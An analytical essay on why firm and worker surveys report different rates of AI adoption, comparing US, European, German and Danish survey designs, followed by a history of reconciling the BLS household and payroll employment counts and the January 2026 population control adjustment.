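By 2023 the Contingent Worker Supplement had a 17-question section covering app-based work in a person's main job and a 15-question section for a second job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* sets out a redesign for July 2026 that replaces both with a single set of 24 questions, about half of them new. The new section covers the previous four weeks, to catch short or occasional work, and includes people who have no job at the time of the interview.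 It also asks what type of work people did through the app, how many days a week they did it and for how many hours a day.

Those details should make false answers easier to spot. Someone who says yes because he checks his work email on his phone will struggle to describe the jobs he got through an app. The 11 tasks in the Census household survey may help in a similar way with AI, because a person has to recognise a particular use before saying yes. But the better questions caused a break in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series, because answers about four weeks from a wider group of people aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

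### What people know about their own use

People are well placed to report what they do themselves. Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey type in their job title and are shown the ten most important tasks for that occupation, taken from a government database. They mark the tasks that are part of their job, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. Bick and colleagues found that more than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one in six. No task has a usage rate above 70%.

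Neither a firm survey nor an AI company's own records can easily provide this. Records of chatbot conversations show what people typed but usually not their occupation. Bick and colleagues point out that OpenAI classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations that include that task. A lawyer revising a contract and a scientist finishing a paper can both be counted as editors.

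People are less reliable about how much time AI saves them, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. In the Census survey, a quarter of those who had used AI in the last week said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 30% said three hours or more, and 10% said none. If the top group saved five hours each, the average is about 1.9 hours per user. Spread over all workers, that is just under 2% of a 38-hour week. The Real-Time Population Survey found 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The agreement is encouraging, but people in both surveys could be overestimating in the same way.

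### What people cannot see

Much AI is built into other software, where its users don't notice it. A warehouse worker may follow a route planned by a machine-learning system, and an office worker may use a spam filter that runs on one, but neither would have much reason to mention it in a survey. Asking about particular products can help people remember using AI, but they can't report AI they never knew about. The supplier or the firm that bought the software is a better source.

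Employees also have a limited view of what their employer does. In August 2026, 49% told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices. Gallup's page also presents this as 49% of US organisations, but because the respondents are workers, the figure is closer to an employment-weighted adoption rate as staff perceive it. Gallup added a "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025 because some employees didn't know whether their organisation had adopted AI, and results from before and after that change aren't comparable.

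Decisions that AI makes about people are even harder to measure with surveys. A job applicant rejected by a screening program usually receives the same letter as one rejected by a recruiter. Applicants can say whether an employer told them that it used software to assess them, but many would have to guess if asked whether software assessed them.

### Answers on behalf of others

Household surveys often save money by letting one adult answer for everyone at the address, as the CPS does. This works reasonably well for asking whether a spouse has a job, but probably works badly for asking about AI. Few people know whether their spouse used a chatbot at work on a given day.

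In June 2025 the Census Bureau's household survey asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. USAFacts' *How Many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises the result as 57% of Americans having used AI tools. But a parent could say yes because a teenager used AI for homework. If two adults in a household each have a 35% chance of using AI, independently, the chance that at least one uses it is 58%. So 57% of households could include someone who uses AI even if only about a third of people use it. The 57% also isn't comparable with the March 2026 figure of 55%, which covers workers' own use of AI in their jobs.

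### A diary of AI use

The American Time Use Survey avoids this problem because it selects one person from each household and accepts answers only from that person. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed adding questions to it about whether people have used AI tools and for what tasks. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the Bureau also wants to know how use varies between groups and occupations, and how it relates to the time people spend on work, housework, education and leisure.

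The survey's main instrument is a diary, for which an interviewer takes each person through the previous 24 hours and records when each activity began and ended. The diary covers a shorter period than most surveys, which ask people to sum up their AI use over weeks or months. Researchers could see, for example, whether people who use AI for household paperwork spend less time on it than people who don't, and what they do with the rest of the day. The Bureau says no other federal survey links AI use to a continuous record of this kind.

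The diary normally records paid work as a block of time without listing the tasks within it, so it will show less about AI use at work than at home, and the added questions will have to fill in the rest. It also covers only one day per person. Somebody who uses AI every Monday looks like a non-user if the interview is about a Thursday, so the results will describe groups better than individuals. A single diary also cannot show whether people who use AI spent their days differently before they started.

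The Bureau plans to ask the questions for two years from January 2027. It first needs clearance from the White House budget office, which it was still seeking when it published the proposal. The public comment period closed on 8 September. Time Use Survey results usually come out in the summer after the year they cover, so even if the questions start on schedule, the first full year of figures is unlikely to appear before mid-2028.

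## Why firms and workers report different rates of AI use

Some of the gap between firm and worker rates comes from weighting. Let *E* be the number of people a firm employs, and let *A* be 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. The firm-weighted rate is the sum of *A* divided by the number of firms. The employment-weighted rate is

Σ(*E* × *A*) ÷ Σ*E*

or the number of workers at firms that use AI, divided by the number of all workers.

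Suppose there are 100 firms, 90 with 4 workers each and 10 with 64 each, for a total of 1,000 workers. Fourteen of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 18%. Those 18 firms employ (14 × 4) + (4 × 64) = 312 people, so the employment-weighted rate is 31%.

Dividing the share of workers employed at AI-using firms by the share of firms that use AI gives the size of the average AI-using firm relative to the average firm. Here the ratio is about 1.7, because AI-using firms average 17.3 workers and all firms average 10. In the 2025–26 BTOS supplement, 18% of firms used AI and they employed 32% of workers, so they were nearly 1.8 times the average size.

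The BTOS rates by firm size for autumn 2026, combined with the employment shares that Allen uses, imply a similar result, with about 23% of firms using AI and those firms employing about 34% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees account for 23 of those 34 percentage points.

### A ceiling on the share of workers who use AI

The employment-weighted rate also provides a test of whether people use AI at firms that report none. If nobody does, each firm has at most *E* × *A* users, so the person rate cannot exceed the employment-weighted rate.

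In late 2025, 41% of American workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 32% worked at firms that reported using AI in the BTOS. Even if every worker at those firms used it, the remaining 9 points would have to come from use that firms did not report, or from differences between the surveys.

Nine points is the minimum, calculated by assuming that everyone at an AI-using firm uses generative AI. If 60% did, workers at those firms would account for only 19 of the 41 points, and the other 22 would have to come from elsewhere.

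The time period explains a good part of the minimum excess. The BTOS question covers two weeks, while the 41% figure has no stated period. Only 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. A two-week rate would fall between 35% and 41%, so matching the periods would shrink the excess to between 3 and 9 points.

The BTOS counts any kind of AI, including machine learning and voice recognition, while the worker survey counts only generative AI. The broader definition should make the firm rate higher than the worker rate, but it is lower. Matching the definitions would therefore widen the gap.

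Differences in who the surveys cover can't explain much of the 9-point gap by themselves. The BTOS leaves out civil servants and self-employed people. If these groups made up a fifth of the workforce, 77% of them would have to use generative AI to account for the whole gap, far above the rate for workers in general.

Firms that don't know whether they use AI are a more plausible explanation for the gap. About one in ten BTOS respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025, and the Census Bureau doesn't count their firms as users. If those firms employed 10% of workers and all of them used AI, the ceiling would rise to 42%. That assumption is extreme, but some of these firms plausibly do use AI, especially large ones where one employee can't see every department.

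Errors on the worker side could matter too. If the Real-Time Population Survey's opt-in panel contains too many AI users, 41% is too high.

### What the Census supplement asked

The BTOS supplement measured one of these possible explanations directly by asking firms about their employees' use of AI as well as their own. It ran for 12 weeks from 17 November 2025, long enough to reach all six panels of firms once. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), the Bureau added the employee questions because data users wanted to know about task-level adoption. It put the new questions through two rounds of cognitive testing, which ended in June 2025.

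The AI section of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) begins with the usual core question, which is whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. It then lists 15 functions, from production to legal compliance, and covers AI use in each over the past six months. A later question is whether employees used AI in the past six months "to assist in any work-related tasks that support business functions", with writing emails as one example. The next two questions cover whether employees used generative AI, with ChatGPT, Copilot and other products named, and for which tasks.

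Firms that reported no AI in any function still had to answer the questions about employees' AI use. Without those answers, the supplement would have missed firms where staff use AI but the business itself does not.

Bonney and colleagues found that 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Among firms already using it, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common functions. This helps explain why the old BTOS question about "producing goods or services" missed so much AI use.

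Use was much higher at very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors. Between 50% and 60% of those firms used AI, and the firms using it employed 60% to 70% of the group's workers.

Bonney and colleagues found that among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported its use for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About 65% of firms reported three or fewer tasks.

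Workers rank the same tasks differently from firms. In the Census household survey, more workers had used AI to search for information than to write. The two surveys' percentages have different bases, so only the order of tasks is comparable, and the household question covered all AI. Still, a manager is likely to see an email or report that a chatbot helped write but unlikely to see a search. Firm surveys may therefore undercount tasks that produce nothing a manager would see.

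### Firms that gave two different answers

Employees used AI for work tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. So at least 5% of firms had employees using AI but did not count themselves as users.

According to an article on the website TinyFish, 14.4% of firms had both kinds of use, 6.8% had only employee use and 2.5% had only use in a business function. That makes 16.9% of firms with AI in a function and 21.2% with employee use, slightly below the 18% and 23% in the paper by Bonney and colleagues. The breakdown may leave out firms that skipped one of the questions or answered "do not know". The article is a secondhand account, so the exact shares are less certain than the minimum of 5%.

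The same person answered both questions for each firm, so the 6.8% reflects AI use that this person knew about and reported. Use that employees hid from management would lower both of the firm's answers, and only a survey of workers could detect it.

Some of the mismatch probably arises because the questions cover different periods. A shop whose manager tried a chatbot in October and then stopped using it would answer yes about the past six months and no about the past two weeks. Comparing the employee question with the list of 15 functions would remove this problem, because both cover six months.

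The rest of the mismatch may reflect what people think it means for a business to use AI. John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, suggested in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that firms know some of their staff use AI for email and similar tasks but do not require it. He also said the mismatch was smaller than the team had expected.

Timing is a weaker explanation for firms that report AI in a function but no employee use, because the employee question covers the longer period. These firms may use AI that runs without an employee operating it, such as software that answers customers' questions on a website or flags suspicious payments.

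Counting every firm that reports employee use raises the maximum share of workers who could be using AI to 41%. That is only about as high as the share of workers who report using it, and a separate survey in early 2026 put that share at 43%. Both figures could be right only if nearly every worker at those firms used AI, so firms must still be missing a good deal of use, or worker surveys must be overstating it.

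### What a European question might find in America

That 43% comes from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in the same weeks of January and February 2026. On average, 32% of the European workers used generative AI for their jobs, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The paper then compares these results with the firm surveys run by the Census Bureau and Eurostat.

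Eurostat asks firms that use any of the eight AI technologies on its list which functions they use AI for. Its survey therefore measures both AI use in production, which the BTOS measured before November 2025, and AI use for any purpose. In early 2025, 4% of EU firms used AI in production and 20% used it for any purpose.

Marketing and sales accounted for much of the difference. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that 35% of AI-using firms in the EU used it for marketing and sales, 31% to organise business processes, and only 21% in production.

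Countries where a larger share of firms use AI in production also tend to have a larger share using it for any purpose, with a correlation of 0.86. About 7% of US firms used AI in production in early 2025. From this, Bick and colleagues estimated that Eurostat's approach would have found 34% using it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, it found 17%.

Newer data make the gap look even wider. By October 2025 the production rate had reached 10%, which predicts an overall rate of 45.4%. The two predictions imply that each extra point of production use adds nearly four points to overall use. However, the highest production rate in any European country was 9%, in Sweden, so the 45.4% figure is an extrapolation beyond the European data.

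Firm size does not explain why the measured rate was half the predicted one. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but Bick and colleagues found a similar gap when they also dropped those firms from the BTOS. Three other differences could still explain the gap.

- Eurostat names eight technologies, while the BTOS asks one general question with a few examples.
- Eurostat asks what firms currently use, while the BTOS asks about the past two weeks.
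- Eurostat wants answers from a senior person responsible for information technology, or from the owner or managing director of a small firm. It specifically rules out people who only do the accounts. The BTOS doesn't say who should answer.

An earlier BTOS supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, provides evidence on the first difference. It listed 18 technologies and found a higher rate of AI use than the core question did. But it asked about a six-month period instead of two weeks, which could also have raised the rate.

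The prediction may also have been too high. The calculation assumes that the American 7% counted only production. A consultant who used a chatbot to plan a client pitch could have answered yes to the old BTOS question without considering whether a pitch is part of "producing goods or services". If many people read it that way, the 7% already included some marketing and administration, and scaling it up by the European ratio counted them twice. Bick and colleagues note that the Bureau meant the old question to be broader than its wording, though they think the Bureau's own tests support the narrow reading.

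The broader question raised the US rate by a factor of 1.7, from about 10% to 17%, far less than the European ratio of five. Either firms still leave out a lot of AI use when answering the new question, or they counted uses outside production when answering the old one. The Bureau could find out which by giving Eurostat's list to a random half of the firms in one BTOS round and the usual question to the other half.

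This comparison shows that much of the original gap between firm and worker rates came from the narrow wording of the old BTOS question. The St. Louis Fed goes too far, however, in calling the gap mostly illusory once that wording is taken into account. The firm rates in this comparison count every firm once, because neither agency publishes the firm-level answers needed to weight them by employment, and a firm-weighted rate close to a worker rate doesn't show that firms and workers agree.

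### Five rates for Germany

Germany has more AI surveys to compare than most countries, and they disagree at least as much as the American ones.

| Who answered | What counted as AI use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, surveyed by Arntz and colleagues | Any AI-supported tool at work | 64% |
| Employees, surveyed by Bick and colleagues | Generative AI for the job | Between 26% and 36% |
| IT decision-makers, for Eurostat | Any of eight technologies | 26% of firms |
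| Employers, in surveys cited by Arntz and colleagues | AI use at the establishment | 10–25% of establishments |
| Senior executives, surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | A similar list of technologies | 65%, employment-weighted |

The 65% rate of AI use reported by executives is particularly hard to reconcile with Eurostat's 26%. The two surveys asked about similar technologies, and Bick and colleagues found large gaps in every category they could compare. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that people answering the BTOS know less about their firms than executives do. That may be true in America, but Eurostat asks for the person in charge of IT to respond, and that person should know at least as much as the finance chief.

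Question order is another possible reason. The executives first answered questions about their own use of AI, which may have led some to count their personal chatbot use as the firm's. The mix of firms may matter too. Haltiwanger and his colleagues found BTOS rates of 50% to 70% among larger firms in the sectors that use AI most. He considers these rates consistent with the Atlanta Fed's figure of nearly 80% and with the 58% in another Federal Reserve survey, which covered about 750 finance chiefs.

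His explanation can't fully account for the Atlanta Fed survey's 78%, because that figure is meant to represent all workers at private firms, and the BTOS rate for all workers at the firms it covers is 32%. A sample would have to consist almost entirely of large firms in AI-heavy sectors to reach even 70%. Running the executive survey again without the questions about personal use would show how much question order matters.

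The rates of AI use in the two worker surveys differ by a factor of about two, although both asked workers about their own jobs. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, asked employees how often they used AI tools for text, speech, images, diagnosis, or physical work with robots. Going through the types one by one probably reminded people of translation software and dictation, which a question about generative AI would miss. Only about 20% used AI tools frequently, so many of the 64% who used them at all are light users.

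Arntz and colleagues also asked each user to name their most important AI tool and say whether their employer had introduced it. Only about a third said yes. They make up about 21% of all employees, which is close to what employers report about their establishments. This suggests that German firms report the AI they bought, while workers report the AI they use. The other two-thirds of users were not necessarily hiding their use, since an employer can know that staff use a free chatbot and approve of it.

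This survey could have tested that idea properly if employers had answered matching questions about AI. Its roughly 9,800 respondents worked at establishments that had taken part in an employer survey in 2021, so researchers can link each employee to an employer's answers. But the 2021 survey was mostly about investment during the pandemic.

### Two Danish surveys that seem to agree

Statistics Denmark surveyed both firms and individuals about AI in 2023 and 2024, and *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The firm survey covered private firms with at least five employees and received 2,326 responses in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024. The survey of individuals randomly sampled people aged 18 to 64 from the population register and received about 1,700 responses each year. Between 19% and 23% of those invited replied, about twice the BTOS response rate.

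Among firms, 31% used at least one of four "core" technologies (machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision and voice recognition), and 33% of individuals said their workplace used AI. Similar shares, 23% of firms and 22% of individuals, answered "don't know". Pulito and colleagues read this as a close match between firms' and individuals' answers, and as support for asking managers about their firms.

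The 31% is a share of firms, while the 33% is a share of workers. If both surveys were accurate, the 33% should match the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, which is probably much higher than 31% because those firms tend to be larger. In the Danish data, firms that used AI had an average of 63 employees, and firms that didn't had an average of 25. If 31% of firms use AI, these averages imply that about 53% of workers are at firms that use it.

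About 20% of workers seem to be at AI-using firms without reporting it. The 22% who answered "don't know" could account for nearly all of them, since adding them to the 33% who reported AI use gives 55%. Awareness of AI at work was concentrated among managers and highly skilled staff, which fits this explanation. A warehouse worker, for example, is less likely than a manager to know that the firm uses machine learning to forecast orders.

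However, Pulito and colleagues write that core AI use was highest among the smallest firms, at around 40%, and only about 20% among firms with more than 100 employees. That would put the employment-weighted rate below 31% and make the workers' 33% look about right. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the averages, or with their own regressions, in which larger firms are more likely to use AI. The averages are probably the better guide, but someone with access to the data could settle the question by publishing the employment-weighted rate.

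The surveys also differ in coverage, since the survey of individuals includes people who work for the government or for very small firms and the firm survey doesn't. The two figures may be similar because several differences happened to cancel out, so their similarity doesn't show that Danish firms and workers give accurate answers, or even that they have the same idea of what AI is.

The Danish surveys also show how much firms' answers depend on the technology the question names. When the 2024 survey asked separately about generative AI, about half of firms said they used it, well above the rate for the core technologies. Pulito and colleagues suspect that the figure includes firms where individual employees simply use ChatGPT. If so, some managers do count their employees' use as the firm's when the question names a familiar kind of tool.

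### Matching answers about the same job

Managers and workers can report similar average rates of AI use and still disagree about many individual workplaces. If 33% of managers and 33% of workers say that their workplace uses AI, they could be talking about the same workplaces or entirely different ones. The only way to tell is to ask a worker and an employer about the same job.

Economists have compared employers' and workers' answers on other subjects. In *How Well Do We Measure Training?* (1997), John Barron, Mark Berger and Dan Black asked employers and workers at the same establishments identical questions about on-the-job training. The two groups reported about the same share of workers receiving training, but employers reported 25% more hours of it. Errors in individual answers were also large enough to considerably weaken the measured effect of training on productivity.

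AI use may be harder to measure than training, because employees usually know whether they have been trained but may not know whether their software contains AI. If AI surveys follow the same pattern as training surveys, firms and workers could agree on how many workers use AI and still disagree on how much they use it. Misclassifying who uses AI would also make its effects on pay and productivity look smaller than they are.

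Denmark may already have some matched answers about AI from workers and their employers. Statistics Denmark can use its registers to identify where each person in the individual survey works and whether that firm answered the firm survey. The firms that responded were large and employed as many as 23% of the workers at all firms the survey covered. On that basis, a few hundred of the roughly 3,400 people who answered the individual survey probably worked at one of them. That is too few to study particular industries, but it should be enough to show how often workers and their employers agree about the same workplace.

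## How two US employment surveys were reconciled

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs two monthly employment surveys. In April 2026, the household survey (CPS) found 162.6 million employed people and the employer survey (CES) found 158.7 million payroll jobs, according to the BLS figures in MishTalk's *Nonfarm Payrolls Jump by 115,000 in April, Employment Declines by 226,000*. Economists have been trying to explain the difference since at least 1962. They can explain most of its size, but only part of how it changes over time.

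### People and jobs

For the CPS, Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households a month and ask what each person aged 16 or over did in the week that includes the 12th. BLS's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines employment broadly, to include anyone who that week did at least one hour of paid work, at least one hour of work in their own business or farm, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a business that a relative owns. People who are temporarily away from a job also count as employed, even if unpaid. Each person counts once, however many jobs they have.

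For the CES, BLS asks roughly 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. A waiter with jobs at two restaurants counts as two jobs in the CES but one employed person in the CPS. The CES leaves out self-employed people who have not incorporated their businesses, nearly all farm workers, nannies and others who work for private households, unpaid family workers, and anyone on unpaid leave.

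The surveys also cover slightly different periods. Employers most often pay every two weeks, so someone who leaves one job and starts another within a pay period can appear on two payrolls. BLS does not know how much this affects the comparison and cannot adjust for it.

The CPS count of employment is much noisier than the CES count because its sample is much smaller. A monthly change has to exceed about 600,000 in the CPS, but only about 136,000 in the CES, before BLS treats it as statistically significant at the 90% level. The CES count is also benchmarked to tax records each year, while the CPS count depends on population estimates.

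### The bridge between the two counts

A bridge is a list of additions and subtractions that turns one survey's count into an estimate of the other's. A presidential committee built an early one in 1962, after the two surveys had moved in opposite directions over the previous year or so. It reduced the difference for December 1960 from 3.4 million to 1 million. *Understanding the employment measures from the CPS and CES survey* (Bowler and Morisi, 2006) describes this history and the version BLS now uses.

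BLS starts from the household count and subtracts five groups that the payroll count omits. It then adds one job for each person with more than one job whose main job is an employee job outside farming. The table shows the calculation for three years, in millions.

| Yearly average, millions | 1994 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people (CPS) | 123.1 | 136.9 | 139.3 |
| Less farm workers | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
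| Less self-employed people outside farming | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Less unpaid family workers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Less workers in private households | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Less workers on unpaid leave | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Plus people with more than one job | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Household count on the payroll concept | 114.3 | 128.8 | 131.8 |
| Payroll jobs (CES) | 114.3 | 131.8 | 131.5 |

The bridge almost completely closed a gap of 8.8 million in 1994 and cut a gap of 7.8 million to 0.3 million in 2004. In 2000 it left the household count 2.9 million short, although the raw counts were only 5.1 million apart, the smallest raw gap of the three years. The raw counts alone would have wrongly suggested that the surveys agreed best in 2000.

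The raw gap was smaller still in April 2026, when the household count was 3.9 million higher than the payroll count. In 2004 the bridge took a net 7.4 million off the household count. The same adjustment would put April's household count, converted to the payroll survey's definition, at about 155 million, some 3.5 million below the payroll count. This estimate is rough because the numbers of self-employed people and second jobs will have changed since 2004, but the payroll count would still be higher unless the net adjustment had nearly halved.

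BLS has published a monthly household employment count adjusted to match the payroll survey's definition of employment since January 1994, when a redesigned CPS made the calculation possible by asking about second jobs every month. For earlier years BLS uses a cruder comparison that counts only nonfarm employees in the household survey. By October 2004 it was also publishing a summary of the two surveys' recent trends and the reasons they differ, which it updated with each monthly jobs report (BLS 2012).

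The bridge has known flaws. Someone with an office job who also works as a self-employed house painter has only one payroll job, but the bridge adds a second. Another flaw is that the monthly CPS counts some independent contractors as employees. When BLS compared it with more detailed supplements, it found that 12% to 15% of independent contractors were recorded this way, about 1.2 million people in February 2001 and 1.4 million in February 2005.

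### The late 1990s: too few people in the household count

For most of the period since 1948, the payroll count was between 1.00 and 1.03 times the number of nonfarm employees in the household survey (CPS). The ratio began to climb in 1992 and was nearly 1.06 by 2000. From 1994 to 2000, the payroll count grew by 4.5 million more than the household count, even after the bridge was applied.

Low population estimates accounted for a third of this discrepancy. The 2000 census showed that the estimates behind the CPS were about 2.6 million too low by January 2000, which had kept about 1.6 million workers out of the household count. Correcting them reduced the discrepancy to just under 3 million.

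BLS then tested other explanations one at a time. The CES has no minimum age, so a boom in teenage work could have raised its total, but the number of employed 15-year-olds grew by only 79,000. The number of people with three or more jobs, whom the bridge undercounts, grew by 21,000. BLS economists had hoped that faster job changing, which puts people on two payrolls at once, would explain more, but the share of CPS respondents who had changed employer since the previous month did not rise. Commuters from Canada and Mexico could have accounted for at most a fifth of the gap, and only if they took most of the new jobs near the border, which is unlikely.

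Undocumented immigrants were a more promising explanation. They may avoid a government interviewer and still appear on a payroll, and the number of payroll records with invalid Social Security numbers rose sharply in the 1990s. But while the undocumented population was growing fast in Texas, Florida, California and New York, the gap was large in Texas and Florida and not especially large in the other two. BLS could not settle the question, and nobody has fully explained the remaining 3 million.

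### The recovery after 2001

After the 2001 recession the surveys diverged the other way. The payroll count kept falling into 2003, while the household count started to grow. Between November 2001 and December 2004, household employment rose by 4 million and payroll employment by 1.6 million. With a presidential election coming in 2004, the gap between the surveys became a political dispute over whether the economy was creating jobs.

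Bowler and Morisi weigh several explanations. Slower job changing meant that fewer people were on two payrolls, which accounted for about 250,000 jobs, or 10% of the discrepancy. New firms appear in the tax records late, but the delay had not grown. The share recorded within 180 days had been about 90% since 1995 and was nearly 93% by 2003. A shift towards contract work fits the pattern, since contractors are not on payrolls. The number of taxpayers with contractor-type income rose by 565,000 between 2001 and 2002, but many of them may also have had an ordinary job.

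Some analysts again doubted the population estimates, this time suspecting they were too high because immigration might have slowed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody could check this before the next census.

The divergence that had caused alarm brought the two surveys back together. The payroll count had been unusually high relative to the household count in 2000, and by 2004 the reconciled counts nearly matched again. This suggests a common cause that adds jobs to the payroll count, but not the household count, in a boom and removes them in a slump. Comparing national totals cannot identify that cause, so researchers had to look at data on individual people.

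### Matching household answers to wage records

*Exploring Differences in Employment between Household and Establishment Data* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2009) matched Current Population Survey respondents with the earnings their employers had reported for unemployment insurance. The match covered 16 states with about half of national employment, in the first quarter of each year from 1996 to 2003, and included 12,000 to 15,000 people a year.

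The comparison covered only jobs that should appear in both sources, so it left out farm work, household work, federal jobs and self-employment. The table gives each group as a share of everyone aged 16 or over.

| | Employer reported a job | No employer reported a job |
|---|---|---|
| CPS shows a job | 49.1% | 10.5% |
| CPS shows no job | 3.4% | 37.1% |

Of the people with a job in the CPS, 17.6%, or nearly 11 million people in those states, had no matching wage record. Of the people with a wage record, 6.4%, or about 3.5 million, had no job in the CPS. Some wage records were missing because matching failed, for example when a worker's employer was in a state outside the study. Correcting for these failures lowers the 17.6% to 15.3%. Part of the 6.4% may not be error, because wage records cover a whole quarter and the CPS asks about only one week in each month. A two-week job between interviews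 would appear only in the wage records.

People whose jobs appeared only in the wage records tended to have marginal work. Workers who earned under $1,000 in the quarter were 28 percentage points more likely to be in this group than those in the middle of the earnings range. Being 65 or older raised the likelihood by 14 points before controlling for job type. For example, a retired teacher who covers a few classes may well tell an interviewer that she is retired.

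People who appeared only in the CPS were more likely to be men, foreign-born, over 65, or at either end of the education scale. They also tended to work intermittently or in fields with many self-employed people. Abraham and colleagues think the less educated among them often worked off the books, while many of the highly educated were contractors who described themselves as employees. Earlier audits of Illinois employers support this, having found that employers paid no unemployment insurance tax on 13.6% of the workers who should have counted as employees.

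The two sources agreed even less on second jobs. Among people with a job in both sources, 69% of those with two or more jobs in the wage records had only one in the CPS. A looser definition of a second job in the CPS lowers this to 54%. This is a serious weakness in the bridge, which relies on CPS answers about second jobs.

These errors also changed with the economy. Between 1996 and 2001, the number of jobs found only in the wage records grew by 2.3 million, while the number found only in the CPS grew by about 600,000. Over the next two years, jobs found only in the wage records fell by about 500,000 and jobs found only in the CPS rose by about 800,000. These swings matched the direction of the national divergences, and they were large given that the states studied have only half the country's workers. Changes in the mix of workers and jobs predicted much of the pattern. Abraham and colleagues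 call the result suggestive because it covers only one business cycle, but it explains more than any of the causes that BLS had tested using totals.

### Population controls and the gap of 2022–24

Matching individual records cannot reveal an error in the estimated size of the population. The Census Bureau scales CPS answers to match *population controls*, which are estimates of how many people there are in each combination of age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The Bureau starts with the last census, adds births, subtracts deaths and adds estimated net immigration. Net immigration is hard to estimate because no single source records everyone who arrives and leaves.

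Suppose the control is 270 million people and 60% of those interviewed have a job. The survey reports 162 million employed. If the control leaves out 3 million immigrants who work at the same rate, the count is 1.8 million too low, even if every interview was perfect. Interviewing more immigrants wouldn't help. The controls have no category for country of birth, so the Bureau would still scale the answers to a total that was too small. The payroll count avoids this error because employers report the people they pay, whether or not the Census Bureau has counted them.

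This became important again in 2022. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, calculated that the household survey's employment count, adjusted to the payroll survey's definition, had risen by 722,000 since March of that year. The official payroll count had risen by 958,000 more than that, and its level was 1.1 million higher. In April 2024, FXStreet's *A Tale of Two Surveys* (2024) reported that the gap in employment growth was still large after this adjustment. It suggested that the most likely cause was a surge in immigration that the population controls did not yet reflect.

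The rival explanation was that the payroll count was too high. BLS's sample cannot yet include newly opened firms, so BLS uses a model to estimate the jobs at those firms, minus the jobs lost at firms that have closed. FXStreet calculated that the model was adding 26,000 more jobs a month than before the pandemic, but did not consider that a major cause of the gap between the surveys.

Both explanations were partly right. In January 2025 new population controls added 2.0 million people to household employment, according to the BLS statement in MishTalk's *Understanding the Enormous BLS Job Report Errors, What Really Happened?*. A year later BLS cut its payroll count for March 2025 by 898,000, as Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* describes. If that error built up evenly over the year since the previous benchmark, payroll growth had been overstated by about 75,000 jobs a month. So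 for part of this period the household count was too low and the payroll count too high, and both errors widened the gap. How much of the gap each error caused is still unclear, partly because the population controls soon changed again.

### The January 2026 adjustment

The next controls moved employment in the opposite direction. According to BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), they reduced the adult population by only 231,000 but the number of employed people by 1.4 million. The main reason was a change in the estimated mix of ages and sexes. The Census Bureau had been combining totals from the 2020 census with demographic details from other sources, and it now used the census for both. The new estimates had 1.5 million fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and 1.3 million more women, many of them 65 or over. Men aged 25 to 54 are much more likely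 to work than women over 65. The estimates also reflected a fall in net immigration.

The unemployment rate for December 2025 was 4.1% under either set of controls, but the share of adults with a job fell from 59.6% to 59.1%.

BLS normally does not revise earlier months, so the whole correction appears as a drop between December 2025 and January 2026, although the error had built up since 2020. Comparisons between months before and after the change are therefore misleading. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that payrolls had grown by 304,000 since the start of the year while household employment had fallen by 1.37 million. The adjustment accounts for the entire fall. American Action Forum's *The Household Survey Story of Employment* contrasts a gain of 506,000 payroll jobs in the year to June 2026 with a fall of over 1 million in household employment. Without the adjustment, household employment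 would also have risen, by up to about 400,000.

The same problem affected coverage of the latest jobs report. Rosenberg (2026) writes in *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November* that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. The adjustment removed 1.4 million, so without it the labour force probably grew.

To remove the artificial drop, BLS produces an alternative history back to April 2020, set out in BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. For each month the calculation is

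experimental estimate = official estimate × (new population ÷ old population) × compositional factor

The population ratio changes from month to month, so it adds missing immigrants back roughly when they arrived. The compositional factor corrects for the mix of people and is the same in every month. BLS derives it from December 2025, the one month it calculated both ways. The published figures give a factor of 0.992 for employment, which is a cut of about 0.8%. That cut accounts for about 1.3 million of the 1.4 million drop, and the smaller population accounts for the rest.

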